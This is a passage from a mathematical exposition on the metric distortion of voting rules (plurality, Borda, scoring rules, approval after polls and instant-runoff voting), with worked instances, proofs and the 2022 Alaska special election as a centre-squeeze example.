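This is 7/3 for three candidates and 2.8 for ten, while the deterministic bounds are 5 and 19. Gross, Anshelevich and Xia proved this lower bound in 2017, and Kempe found a rule that attains it:

- With probability (m − 2)/(m − 1), the rule elects the first choice of a random voter.
- With probability 1/(m − 1), it elects a candidate with probability proportional to the square of the candidate's number of first places.

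The squares favour candidates with many supporters. On the equal profile they make no difference, and each candidate wins with probability 1/m.

A lottery based on full rankings can use a popular candidate to lower the distortion further. Seddighin and Seddighin mix a candidate b, whom a share s of the voters rank first, with another candidate a, chosen by a weighted form of Plurality Veto. The total distance to b can be much larger than the total distance to X only if b's supporters are far from X, and the total distance to a can be much larger only if the other voters are far from X. Both cannot happen to the full extent at once, so a suitable lottery between a and b has distortion at most 3 − 2s²/(1 − s + s²). If half the voters rank b first, b wins with probability 2/3 and the bound is 7/3. If a quarter do, the bound is about 2.85.

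### Approval voting after a poll

First-choice counts become more useful if voters see them before voting. Frank and Peters (2026), in *A Constant Metric Distortion Protocol for Approval Voting Given Plurality Polls*, study a two-step procedure. A poll shows voters how many of them rank each candidate first. Each voter then goes down her ranking, approving candidates until those she has approved together have at least a fraction t of all first choices. The candidate with the most approvals wins.

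On the line instance with five candidates and t = 1/2, each candidate has a fifth of the first places, so each voter approves three candidates. The four voters at 1 each approve three of the four good candidates, giving 12 approvals in total. At least one good candidate therefore has at least three approvals, while b has one.

For every t, the distortion of this procedure is exactly

max((2 − t)/t, (3 − t)/(1 − t))

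Each term comes from a different family of instances. The first term is larger when t is small, and voters then approve too few candidates. In an example with 100 voters and t = 0.3, a poor candidate a has 31 first places, and these voters approve nobody else. The other 69 voters each have their own favourite and rank 69 good candidates in circular order, with a last. Each of them must approve 30 candidates to reach the threshold, so each good candidate gets 30 approvals, and a wins with 31. As in the plurality instance, the 31 voters are at distance 1 from every candidate, and the 69 are at distance 0 from the good candidates and 2 from a. The total distance is 31 + 138 = 169 for a and 31 for a good candidate, a ratio of 5.45. The ratio approaches 1.7/0.3, or about 5.67, as the number of voters grows.

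When t is large, voters approve too many. Take 100 voters and t = 1/2, so that a voter stops when her approved candidates hold 50 first places. The good candidate is now b, and a is again the poor one:

| Voters | Ballot | Distance to b | Distance to a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | b, a, then the rest | 0 | 2 |
| 51 | own favourite, b, a, then the rest | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | a, then the rest, with b last | 1 | 1 |
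| Social cost | | 52 | 250 |

The 51 voters in the second row all have different favourites. Each of them covers 1 first place with her favourite and 49 once she adds b, which is short of 50, so she must also approve a. The 48 voters in the first row cover only 48 with b, so they must approve a too. The last voter reaches 50 before she gets to b, her last choice. All 100 voters therefore approve a, and 99 approve b. The ratio is 250/52, or about 4.81, and approaches 5 as the electorate grows.

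As t increases, the first term falls and the second rises, so the best threshold is where they are equal. This happens at t = (3 − √5)/2, about 0.382, where both terms equal 2 + √5, or about 4.24.

For large m, no other method of turning the poll into approvals would improve on 4.24, provided that it treats voters alike and each voter approves candidates from the top of her ranking down. Frank and Peters prove this with polls in which all candidates are level. Because the method treats voters alike, they then all approve the same number of candidates, k. Kempe's instance gives a ratio of (2m − k)/k for small k, and a version of the table above gives (3m − k)/(m − k + 2) for large k. Even the best choice of k leaves a ratio that tends to 2 + √5 as m grows.

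The guarantee of 4.24 assumes that voters answer the poll honestly and follow the procedure, but a small polling error weakens it only slightly. Suppose that, for every ballot and every k, the poll's estimate of the combined share of first places held by the ballot's top k candidates is off by at most ε. The second term then becomes (3 − t − ε)/(1 − t − ε), and the first is unchanged. At t = 0.382, an error of three percentage points raises the bound to about 4.40. With a million voters and ten candidates, a random sample of about 12,000 voters is enough to keep the error this small with probability 99%.

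### Voters who make random errors

All of these instances assume that voters rank candidates exactly by distance, and the worst ones rely on voters who are almost indifferent. Real voters might make mistakes when the distances are so close. In *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Goyal and Sarmasarkar (2024) let each voter rank one candidate above another with a probability that depends on the ratio of the two distances. In their main example, a voter at distances x and y from two candidates prefers the first with probability y^θ/(x^θ + y^θ), where θ > 1. If the second candidate is three times as far away as the first, this probability is 9/10 for θ = 2 and approaches 1 as θ grows.

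Plurality's distortion remains linear in m. In an example with θ = 2 and four candidates, W is at 1 and the three good candidates are close together around 0. A voter at 0.71 prefers W to a good candidate with probability 0.854. If 29.3% of the voters are there and the rest are at 0, W's expected share of first places is 0.293 × 0.854, or 25%, the same as each of the others, so a few extra voters at W make it win. The average distance is 0.207 to a good candidate and 0.793 to W, a ratio of 3.83.

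The position 0.71 is a compromise for the designer. A voter closer to W is more likely to vote for W, but adds more to the cost of the good candidates. The best position gives the most probability of a vote per unit of distance from them. If this largest value is g, the ratio is mg − 1. The number g lies between 1 and 2, and is about 1.21 for θ = 2. For four candidates:

| θ | Plurality's distortion in large elections |
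|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.47 |
| 2 | 3.83 |
| 4 | 4.68 |
| no errors | 7 |

Random errors thus reduce the distortion but cannot bring the slope below 1. When θ is close to 1 and there are few candidates, an instance with voters at the good candidates and at two other locations can have slightly higher distortion than this one.

The calculation assumes that a voter at 0.71 ranks W either above all three good candidates or below all three. The model permits this because it fixes only pairwise probabilities. In the more specific Plackett–Luce model, a voter ranks each candidate first with probability proportional to 1/distance^θ. Each good candidate then has a separate chance of being first, and W is first with probability 0.66 instead of 0.85. Goyal and Sarmasarkar show that plurality's distortion still grows linearly with m.

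Plurality Veto also loses its guarantee of distortion at most 3 in the Plackett–Luce model. Its distortion grows at least in proportion to m^(1/(θ+1)), which is the cube root of m for θ = 2. In the instance that proves this, the best candidate is alone at 0 and all the others are at 1. Most voters are near 0, but there are so many candidates at 1 that these voters often rank one of them first by mistake.

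## Borda, veto and other scoring rules: one instance with adjustable numbers

Plurality counts only first choices, so a natural remedy for vote splitting is to give points for lower places too. A *scoring rule* has fixed weights ω1 ≥ ω2 ≥ … ≥ ωm ≥ 0 and gives a candidate ωj points for each ballot that ranks them in place j. The candidate with the most points wins. The Borda rule gives m − 1 points for first place, m − 2 for second, and so on down to 0 for last. Veto gives one point for every place except the last, and k-approval gives one point for each of the first k places.

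Anshelevich and colleagues found elections where each of these rules has high distortion, but left open whether another scoring rule could keep the distortion below a constant. Skowron and Elkind proved that none can. They use one family of elections on a line and adjust its numbers to fit each rule's points.

### The template

Put z candidates, a1 to az, at 1, and the other m − z candidates, b1 to b(m−z), at −1. The voters stand at two places:

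| Number of voters | Position | Ballot | Distance to each a | Distance to each b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z·n1 | 0 | b1, b2, …, then the a's in rotating order | 1 | 1 |
| z·n2 | 1 | the a's in rotating order, then b1, b2, … | 0 | 2 |

"Rotating order" means that the voters at each position are split equally among the cyclic orders of the a's, with one group starting from a1, the next from a2, and so on, so all the a's get the same total. The b's always appear in the same order, so no other b gets more points than b1.

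The social cost is z·n1 for each a and z·n1 + 2z·n2 for each b, so the ratio is 1 + 2·n2/n1. The designer therefore wants as many voters at 1 as possible while b1 still wins.

To find the limit, we rescale the weights so that ω1 = 1 and ωm = 0, which does not change the winner. Let F_z be the sum of the first z weights and L_z the sum of the last z.

- b1 is first on z·n1 ballots and in place z + 1 on z·n2 ballots, for a total of z·n1 + z·n2·ω_{z+1}.
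- Each a occupies each of the last z places on n1 ballots and each of the first z places on n2 ballots, for a total of n1·L_z + n2·F_z.

The first total is larger exactly when

n2/n1 < R(z) = (z − L_z) / (F_z − z·ω_{z+1})

The numerator of R(z) comes from b1's lead among the voters at 0, and the denominator from the lead of the a's among the voters at 1. The vote is tied when n2/n1 = R(z), so the distortion is at least 1 + 2R(z) for every z from 1 to m − 1. Plurality's line instance is the case z = m − 1, where R(z) = m − 1.

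### Borda: one good candidate and many poor ones

For Borda with three candidates, the points are 2, 1 and 0. Take z = 1, so that a is alone at 1 and both b1 and b2 are at −1. Then b1 has 2·n1 + n2 points and a has 2·n2, which are equal when n2 = 2·n1. Three voters are enough:

| Voter | Position | Ballot | Points for a | Points for b1 | Distance to a | Distance to b1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
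| 1 | 0 | b1, b2, a | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | a, b1, b2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | a, b1, b2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | | | 4 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

If the tie-breaking rule picks b1, the ratio is 5. Copying the electorate and adding one more voter like voter 1 breaks the vote tie, as it did for plurality. Moving b2 to −1.01 and voter 1 to −0.01 removes the distance ties and leaves a ratio of about 4.94.

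Two of the three voters rank a first, so plurality would elect a. Borda doesn't, because of b2, which no voter ranks first. Voter 1 ranks b2 between b1 and a, so b1 leads a by two points on her ballot. The other two voters rank b1 directly below a, so a leads b1 by only one point on each of their ballots. Without b2, a would win by two votes to one.

The ratio grows as more poor candidates are added. With ten candidates, one voter at 0 can balance nine voters at 1. Candidate b1 gets 9 + 9 × 8 = 81 points and a gets 9 × 9 = 81, although 90% of the voters rank a first. The cost is 19 for b1 and 1 for a. In general, ω2 is (m − 2)/(m − 1) after rescaling, so R(1) = 1/(1 − ω2) = m − 1 and the ratio is 2m − 1.

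Anshelevich and colleagues prove a matching upper bound. Suppose k of the n voters prefer the Borda winner W to the best candidate X. Each of them gives W at most m − 1 more points than X, and each of the others gives X at least one more point than W. Since W wins, k(m − 1) ≥ n − k, so k is at least n/m. The upper bound from the first section is then 2m − 1, the same as for plurality. Measured by median cost, Borda's distortion is unbounded for three or more candidates, because most voters in these elections are exactly at a.

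Borda and plurality have equally bad worst cases, but Borda does better when voters make random errors. In the Plackett–Luce model of the previous section, plurality's distortion stays linear in m. Goyal and Sarmasarkar find that Borda's distortion stays bounded when the reliability parameter θ is below 2 and grows only like m^(1−2/θ) when θ is above 2, for example like √m when θ = 4. The template helps to explain this, because it requires every voter to rank b1 above all the other candidates at −1. Voters who make random errors would shuffle candidates at the same point, and b1 would lose its advantage.

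### Veto and k-approval: no bound in m

Under veto with at least three candidates, or k-approval with k between 2 and m − 1, second place earns as many points as first. With z = 1, the voters at 1 rank a first and b1 second, so they give each one point. They give a no lead over b1, and the denominator of R(1) is zero. A single voter at 0, who ranks b1 first and a last, makes b1 win, however many voters are at 1.

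With three candidates and 100 voters, one at 0 and 99 at 1, veto gives b1 100 points, a 99 and b2 1, so b1 wins. The voters' total distance is 1 + 2 × 99 = 199 to b1 and 1 to a. With n voters, one at 0 and the rest at 1, the ratio is 2n − 1, so no function of m alone can bound the distortion.

If W wins outright, at least one voter must give W more points than X, so the ratio cannot exceed 2n − 1, the ceiling for k = 1. An unfavourable tie-breaking rule removes this limit. If every voter stands at X and ranks W second, X and W tie under veto, and electing W gives an infinite ratio.

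A small gap between the first two places prevents this but can still leave a large ratio. Skowron and Elkind mention that the Eurovision Song Contest uses a scoring rule. Each ballot gives 12 points to the top song, 10 to the second, and 8 down to 1 to the next eight. One voter at 0 can therefore balance six at 1. Candidate b1 gets 12 + 6 × 10 = 72 points, and a gets 6 × 12 = 72. The total distance is 13 for b1 and 1 for a.

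### Choosing the points for three candidates

Giving second place more points helps when good candidates split the first-place votes, but it also helps a poor candidate whom most voters rank second. The trade-off is easy to see with three candidates, because z can only be 1 or 2. If first place is worth 1, second place s and last place 0, the template gives R(1) = 1/(1 − s) and R(2) = (2 − s)/(1 + s).

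| Points | R(1) | R(2) | Larger ratio of costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 (plurality) | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 4, 1, 0 | 4/3 | 7/5 | 3.8 |
| 2, 1, 0 (Borda) | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 1, 1, 0 (veto) | unbounded | 1/2 | unbounded |

With points 4, 1, 0, the election that gives the ratio 3.8 has 24 voters. Ten are at 0 and rank b1 first; five of them rank a1 second and five rank a2 second. The other 14 are at 1 and rank b1 last; seven of them rank a1 first and seven rank a2 first. b1 gets 10 × 4 = 40 points, and a1 and a2 each get 5 × 1 + 7 × 4 + 7 × 1 = 40. The total distance is 10 × 1 + 14 × 2 = 38 to b1 and 10 to each of a1 and a2.

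The two values of R are equal when s = 2 − √3, about 0.27. The larger ratio of costs is then 2 + √3, about 3.73, and any other s makes it larger. So even with three candidates, no scoring rule can match the best deterministic rules, which have distortion 3.

### A bound for every list of points

With more candidates, a rule's designer has more weights to choose, but Skowron and Elkind prove that for m ≥ 3, some z gives R(z) ≥ √(ln m − 1) whatever the weights. With λ = 1/√(ln m − 1), the aim is to find a z with R(z) ≥ 1/λ.

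1. If ω2 is above 1 − λ, take z = 1. Then R(1) = 1/(1 − ω2), which is more than 1/λ.
2. Otherwise, every weight after the first is at most 1 − λ. The last z places never include first place, so L_z is at most z(1 − λ), and the numerator of R(z) is at least zλ.
3. The denominator is z times a gap, namely the average of the first z weights minus the next weight, ω_{z+1}. If the gap is at most λ² for some z, then R(z) ≥ zλ/(zλ²) = 1/λ for that z, as required.
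4. Suppose instead that the gap is above λ² for every z. Including ω_{z+1} then lowers the average by more than λ²/(z + 1). The average starts at ω1 = 1, so the average of all m weights is below 1 − λ²(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m).
5. The sum in brackets is larger than ln m − 1, which equals 1/λ². The average of all the weights would therefore be negative, which is impossible.

Every scoring rule thus has distortion at least 1 + 2√(ln m − 1). This formula exceeds the universal bound of 3 only when m ≥ 8, and it gives 3.08 at m = 8. It is weak for small m because the estimates in the proof are loose there. The template's elections already give 3.73 for three candidates.

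A small change to the proof gives a much stronger bound. Let A be the average of all m weights and R the largest of the values R(z). If R is infinite, there is nothing to prove. The weights never increase down the list, so the average of the last z is at most A, and the numerator of R(z) is at least z(1 − A). The gap in step 3 is therefore at least (1 − A)/R for every z. As in step 4, the average falls by at least (1 − A)/R × (1/2 + … + 1/m) in total. It falls from 1 to A, which is exactly 1 − A, so R is at least 1/2 + … + 1/m.

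This makes the distortion of every scoring rule at least 1 + 2(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m), which grows like 2 ln m:

| Candidates | 1 + 2√(ln m − 1) | 1 + 2(1/2 + … + 1/m) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.24 | 3.17 |
| 8 | 3.08 | 4.44 |
| 100 | 4.80 | 9.37 |
| 1,000 | 5.86 | 13.97 |

### The harmonic rule

The linear bounds for plurality and Borda are far above these values. To show that the distortion of some scoring rule grows more slowly, Skowron and Elkind used the *harmonic rule*, which gives 1/j points for place j. With three candidates, the points are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, which rescale to the 4, 1 and 0 in the earlier table.

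For the harmonic rule, the template with z = m − 1 gives R(z) = (m − H_m)/(H_m − 1), where H_m = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. The ratio of costs is 8.3 for ten candidates and 46 for a hundred, compared with 19 and 199 for both plurality and Borda. The harmonic rule's distortion is therefore at least of order m/ln m. Skowron and Elkind proved an upper bound of order m/√(ln m), and these two bounds were the best known in 2017.

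Their upper-bound proof looks at voters near the best candidate. Let W be the winner, X the best candidate and D the distance between them. Call a voter *close* if she is less than D/6 from X, and let G be the group of z candidates less than D/3 from X, including X. The triangle inequality gives two facts about a close voter's ballot:

- She ranks everyone in G above W, so W is in place z + 1 or lower.
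- She ranks nobody from outside G above X. If X is in place p, members of G therefore fill the first p places.

X earns many points from this ballot if p is small, and other members of G do if p is large. Either way, W falls behind among the close voters, so W can win only if enough voters are not close. If u voters are close, the other n − u are each at least D/6 from X, and the ratio of costs is at most 1 + 6n/(n − u).

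Adding X's points to the average points in G improves the estimate. A close voter's ballot contributes at least 1/p + H_p/z to this sum. The expression decreases as p grows, so it is smallest at p = z, where it equals (1 + H_z)/z. W gets at most 1/(z + 1) from the same ballot and at most one point from each other voter. Since W wins, twice W's total must be at least the sum for X and G, which gives

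2(n − u) ≥ u·[(1 + H_z)/z − 2/(z + 1)]

The bracket is at least of order (ln m)/m, so n/(n − u) is at most of order m/ln m. This matches the template's lower bound, so the harmonic rule's distortion is exactly of order m/ln m.

### How close can a scoring rule come?

The 2021 survey by Anshelevich and colleagues still gave √(log m) as the order of the general lower bound and knew of no scoring rule better than order m, though it did not mention the harmonic rule's small gain. No later paper, up to December 2026, appears to name a scoring rule that comes close to the lower bound. Research moved to other kinds of rules. *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (2026) uses lists of points in a family of rules called Positional Scoring Matching, which includes Plurality Matching, a rule that guarantees a distortion of at most 3. But these rules use the points to look for a matching instead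 of electing the candidate with the highest total, so the template's bound does not apply to them.

The stronger bound above shows that no scoring rule can have distortion of order √(ln m). But the close-voter argument proves that order ln m is possible with suitable weights. These weights fall from 1 to 0 in steps proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, and so on, so the step after place j is 1/(j·H_{m−1}). With four candidates, the weights scaled to whole numbers are 11, 5, 2 and 0, with steps of 6, 3 and 2.

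Consider again a close voter who ranks X in place p.

- X's lead over W on her ballot includes the steps after places p to z. There are z − p + 1 of these, each at least 1/(z·H).
- The candidates in the first p places all belong to G. The step after place j, for j up to p, separates j of them from W, so it adds j × 1/(j·H) = 1/H to their combined lead. Together they lead W by at least p/H points, and the average lead in G is at least p/(z·H).

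The two leads add up to more than 1/H on every close voter's ballot. So X or some other member of G leads W by more than u/(2H) points among the close voters. Each of the other n − u voters can give W at most one point more than that candidate. Since W wins, n − u is at least u/(2H), and n/(n − u) is at most 1 + 2H. The ratio of costs is then at most 7 + 12H.

For a thousand candidates, this guarantee is about 97, while Borda's distortion is 1,999. For the rule with this guarantee, the template with z = 1 gives a lower bound of 1 + 2H, about 16. The two bounds have very different constants, but both grow like ln m, as does the lower bound for every scoring rule. Skowron and Elkind had left open whether any scoring rule could do as well as IRV, for which they proved an upper bound of order ln m.

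## Instant-runoff voting: eliminating the best candidate early

The instance that gives plurality high distortion does not do so for instant-runoff voting (IRV), because the votes of the eliminated good candidates all transfer to the last good candidate remaining.

For IRV to elect a poor candidate, the construction must keep votes from gathering near the best candidate. The best candidate must be eliminated early, and each later elimination must transfer the votes of the best candidate's former supporters to a candidate slightly farther away.

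### Three candidates on a line

Put candidates L, C and R at −2, 0 and 2, and one voter at each of −1, 0 and 1:

| Voter | Position | Ballot | Distance to L | Distance to C | Distance to R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | L, C, R | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | C, R, L | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | R, C, L | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Social cost | | | 6 | 2 | 6 |

Each candidate has one first-place vote, and the tie-breaking rule eliminates C. Voter 2 is equally far from L and R, and her ballot passes to R, who beats L by two votes to one. R has a social cost of 6 and C has a social cost of 2, so the ratio is 3.

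The example does not need either kind of tie. With 100 copies of each voter, plus one extra voter at −1 and another at 1, L and R each have 101 first places and C has 100, so C is eliminated without a tie. The costs are 604 for R and 202 for C, a ratio of 2.99. Moving the three original voters to −1.01, 0.01 and 1.01 makes every preference in the table strict and gives a ratio of 2.95.

No election with three candidates gives a higher ratio, because IRV is then the same rule as the top-two runoff, whose distortion is exactly m. With four candidates the two rules differ. If a second good candidate joins C at 0, with a voter of its own, the runoff can still elect R, and the ratio rises to 4. Under IRV, C's vote transfers to the second good candidate, who then has two votes and wins.

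### The centre squeeze

In the three-candidate instance, C beats both L and R head-to-head by two votes to one, which makes C the *Condorcet winner*. A *centre squeeze* occurs when such a candidate is eliminated early because rivals on both sides take too many first-place votes.

A well-known case is Alaska's first ranked-choice election, the August 2022 special election for its US House seat. According to *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023), Nick Begich received 53,810 first-place votes, Sarah Palin 58,974 and Mary Peltola 75,799. Begich was eliminated, and Peltola beat Palin by about three percentage points. But *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* (2022) finds that more voters preferred Begich to each opponent, by 87,859 to 79,451 against Peltola and by 101,217 to 63,618 against Palin.

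Palin was a spoiler, a losing candidate whose presence changes the winner. Without her, Begich would have won. L is the spoiler in the instance on the line. If L does not run, voter 1 supports C, who beats R by two votes to one.

The Alaskan ballots do not show how much worse Peltola was for the voters than Begich, or whether she was worse at all. Among voters who expressed a preference between the two, the upper bound from the first section limits the ratio to 1 + 2 × 87,859/79,451, or about 3.21. The ratio could also be below 1, because the majority that preferred Begich may have preferred him only slightly.

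Such outcomes are rare in the available data. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) reports that IRV misses the Condorcet winner 1.1% of the time, less often than any of the Borda variations it compares. Another known case, also discussed in *BallotRank* (2026), is the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, where Andy Montroll lost even though he would have beaten every rival head-to-head. These counts leave out moderate candidates who did not run because they expected to be squeezed.

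### From one step to many

A ratio well above 3 requires many voters near the best candidate X and a winner W who is much farther away. But IRV eliminates only candidates with few votes, so if most voters are near X and support the same one or two candidates, those candidates will survive.

The votes of X's neighbours must therefore be spread over many candidates at first, then transfer to fewer candidates, farther from X, as the count proceeds. The outer candidates also need some voters of their own, or they would be eliminated before receiving any transfers. These voters are far from X and raise its cost, so the construction should use as few of them as possible.

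Skowron and Elkind meet these demands with a tree. It has h layers, with the leaves in layer 1 and the root in layer h. Every node in layer i, for i from 2 to h, has

y_i = 2^i + 2^(i−2) − 2

children in the layer below, which is 3, 8, 18 and 38 for layers 2 to 5. One additional node, the hub, is joined to every leaf. Each edge has length 1, and the distance between two nodes is the length of the shortest path. There is one candidate at every node. The hub is the good candidate and the root will be the winner.

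Each leaf has one voter. A higher node has as many voters as the whole branch below any one of its children, including the child itself. With four layers, the election looks like this:

| Layer | Candidates | Voters at each | Voters in the layer | Distance to the hub | Distance to the root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (leaves) | 432 | 1 | 432 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 144 | 1 | 144 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 18 | 4 | 72 | 3 | 1 |
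| 4 (root) | 1 | 36 | 36 | 4 | 0 |

IRV then proceeds as follows, with every vote tie falling in the root's favour:

1. The hub has no first places and goes out.
2. Each leaf has one vote, as does each candidate in layer 2. The leaves go out one by one. The nearest remaining candidate for a leaf's voter is the parent, at distance 1, because the other leaves are at distance 2.
3. Each candidate in layer 2 now has its own vote and three from its leaves, a total of 4. The candidates in layer 3 also have 4 each. Layer 2 goes out, and its votes move up.
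4. Each candidate in layer 3 now has 4 + 8 × 4 = 36 votes, the same as the root. Layer 3 goes out, and the root wins with all 684 votes.

The voters' total distance to the root is 432 × 3 + 144 × 2 + 72 = 1,656, and their total distance to the hub is 432 + 144 × 2 + 72 × 3 + 36 × 4 = 1,080, giving a ratio of 1.53. The construction needs many vote ties but no distance ties, since each vote passes to a candidate who is strictly nearer than all the others still in the race. The extra ballots described in the first section can break the vote ties.

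### Growth of order √(log m)

For a tree of any height h, let z be the number of leaves. Layer 2 has z/3 voters, and each higher layer has half as many voters as the layer directly below it.

- Every leaf is h − 1 edges from the root, so the root costs at least (h − 1)z.
- The hub costs less than z + (z/3)(2 + 3/2 + 4/4 + 5/8 + …). The infinite sum in the second pair of brackets is 6, so the hub always costs less than 3z.

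The ratio is therefore more than (h − 1)/3, which grows without limit as layers are added. Skowron and Elkind round the sums slightly differently and get h/4.

The number of candidates grows much faster than the height. Since y_i is less than 2^(i+1), there are fewer than 2^(3 + 4 + … + (h+1)) leaves, and the exponent is about h²/2. So log m is of order h², and the height is of order √(log m). This gives the published lower bound that IRV's distortion grows at least in proportion to √(log m).

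The ratios themselves are small for any number of candidates that could appear on a ballot:

| Height | Candidates | Cost of root / cost of hub |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34 | 56/52, or 1.08 |
| 4 | 596 | 1.53 |
| 5 | 22,612 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 1.8 million | 2.49 |
| 7 | 279 million | 2.99 |
| 8 | 89 billion | 3.51 |

The distortion from the tree construction exceeds the universal bound of 3 only once the tree reaches height 8, which requires about 89 billion candidates. The theorem describes how distortion grows with the number of candidates, but it doesn't give a useful bound for an election of ordinary size.

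### Why the distortion is at most of order log m

Skowron and Elkind also proved that IRV's distortion grows no faster than log m. Anagnostides, Fotakis and Patsilinakos (2021) found a shorter proof in *Dimensionality, Coordination, and Robustness in Voting*, which tracks the voters near the best candidate as their favourites are eliminated. The version here gives a bound with twice their leading constant.

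Let W be the winner, X the best candidate and D the distance between them. Let H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m and r = D/(8H − 6). Call a voter *near* if she is less than r from X, and suppose that more than half of the n voters are near.

1. At the start, each near voter is less than r from her favourite, because X is already that close.
2. Suppose IRV eliminates candidate a. The near voters cannot all support a, since a would then have a majority. So some near voter u supports another candidate, c.
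3. Let v be a near voter who supported a. Any two near voters are less than 2r apart, so d(v,c) is less than 2r + d(u,c). Voter u likes c at least as much as a, so d(u,c) ≤ d(u,a), which is less than 2r + d(v,a). Voter v can therefore turn to c, who is less than 4r farther from her than a was. Her new favourite is no farther than c.
4. With s candidates left, the eliminated candidate has at most n/s votes. At most n/s near voters have to move, out of more than n/2. The average distance from a near voter to her current favourite therefore rises by less than 8r/s.
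5. Over all rounds, from s = m down to s = 2, the average rises by less than 8r(H − 1). At the end everyone supports W, so the near voters are on average less than r + 8r(H − 1) = (8H − 7)r from W.

But a near voter is more than D − r = (8H − 7)r from W, which is a contradiction. So at least half the voters are at distance r or more from X, and the cost of X is at least nr/2. The cost of W exceeds the cost of X by at most nD, so the ratio of W's cost to X's is at most 1 + 2D/r = 16H − 11.

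For a thousand candidates, this is about 109, compared with 1,999 for plurality. The logarithm comes from the sum of the terms 1/s. While many candidates remain, the one with the fewest votes has a small share of the electorate, so eliminating that candidate can move only a few voters.

In their original proof, Skowron and Elkind count candidates instead, which helps explain the size of their tree. Suppose three quarters of the voters are near X, and divide the space around X into rings of equal width. At some point all these voters support candidates in or just inside one ring. If the ring has y candidates, one of them gets at least a share 1/(y + 1) of the near voters. When IRV eliminates this candidate, every remaining candidate farther out must have at least as many votes, all from the other quarter of the electorate. So fewer than (y + 1)/3 candidates can remain two rings farther out.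 The number of candidates thus falls by a factor of about three with every two rings, and m candidates can fill only about log m rings.

### A tree with fewer candidates

The lower bound of order √(log m) and the upper bound of order log m leave a gap. The 2022 conference version of *Dimensionality and Coordination in Voting* (Anagnostides, Fotakis and Patsilinakos) still gives these two orders for general metrics, and no later publication, up to December 2026, appears to improve on either. Research has moved to more restricted spaces, as in *Metric Distortion of STV on the Line* (Anthony, Chung and colleagues, 2025).

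Changing the numbers in the tree closes most of the gap. The elimination order works for any number of children, as long as each higher node has as many voters as one branch below it. Suppose every node above the leaves has y children. Layer 2 then has z/y voters, and each layer above it has 1 + 1/y times as many as the one below. If y is small, the upper layers have so many voters that the total distance to the hub is too large. If y = h², each upper layer has about z/h² voters. For h of at least 3, the distances from the upper-layer voters to the hub add up to less than z, so the total distance from all voters to the hub is less than 2z and the ratio is more than (h − 1)/2.

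This tree has h^(2h−2) leaves, and the total number of candidates is less than twice that. Its height and the ratio are therefore both of order log m/log log m. The upper bound is larger by a factor of order log log m. This is an unpublished calculation based on Skowron and Elkind's construction.

The saving in candidates is large even for trees of moderate height. With five layers and 40 children per node, the root has a social cost of 10,630,440 and the hub has 3,498,365, a ratio of 3.04. This takes about 2.6 million candidates instead of 89 billion, though 2.6 million is still far more than any election has.

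### Moving voters halfway to the hub

Skowron and Elkind place each voter at their favourite candidate. In the instances for plurality and for two candidates, much of the distortion came from voters halfway between two candidates. Placing voters this way in the tree gives far higher distortion. The figures below are again calculations, not published bounds.

Take a root with 20 children, which we can call the middle nodes. Each middle node has 20 leaves, and the hub is joined to all 400 leaves, which makes 422 candidates. Put one voter at each middle node and 21 at the root. Each leaf also has one voter, but she stands halfway along the edge between her leaf and the hub:

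| Voters | Number | Distance to the hub | Distance to the root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf voters | 400 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Middle-node voters | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| Root voters | 21 | 3 | 0 |
| Social cost | | 303 | 1,020 |

The ratio is 1,020/303, or 3.37. If the leaf voters stood at their leaves, it would be only 820/503, or 1.63.

The eliminations now depend on three distance ties, which the designer settles in the ballots of the leaf voters:

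1. A leaf voter is 0.5 from both her leaf and the hub, and ranks her leaf first. The hub has no first places and goes out.
2. Each leaf and each middle node has one vote, and the leaves go out. A leaf voter is 1.5 from her own middle node and 1.5 from every other leaf. She ranks the middle node higher, so her vote moves up.
3. Each middle node now has 21 votes, as many as the root. The middle nodes go out. A leaf voter is 2.5 from the root and 2.5 from every other middle node, and she ranks the root higher.

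The root wins, although 400 of the 441 voters are five times as far from it as from the hub.

The other voters can also move. A systematic way to place them is a *biased metric*, a device due to Charikar and Ramakrishnan that Sun and Zhu restate for short ballots. The designer gives each candidate c a number x_c ≥ 0, with x_X = 0 for the good candidate X. The ballots then determine the distances of each voter v:

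- Her distance to X is half the largest difference x_a − x_b over all pairs in which she ranks a above b, or 0 if no difference is positive.
- Her distance to another candidate c is larger than this by the smallest number among c and the candidates she ranks below c.

These distances always form a metric consistent with the ballots. For any profile and winner, some choice of the numbers gives a ratio at least as large as any other consistent metric gives.

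In the election with 422 candidates, give the hub the number 0, the leaves 1, and both the middle nodes and the root 2. The ballots below produce the same eliminations as before:

| Voters | Ballot | Distance to the hub | Distance to the root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf voters | own leaf, hub, own middle node, other leaves, root, other middle nodes | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Middle-node voters | own middle node, hub, leaves, root, other middle nodes | 1 | 3 |
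| Root voters | root, hub, leaves, middle nodes | 1 | 1 |

For example, a leaf voter ranks her leaf (number 1) above the hub (number 0). No other pair on her ballot has a larger difference, so she is 0.5 from the hub. The root and every candidate she ranks below it have the number 2, so she is 2.5 from the root. Every voter is now halfway between the hub and her first choice. The voters' distances to the hub total 200 + 20 + 21 = 241 and their distances to the root total 1,000 + 60 + 21 = 1,081, a ratio of 4.49.

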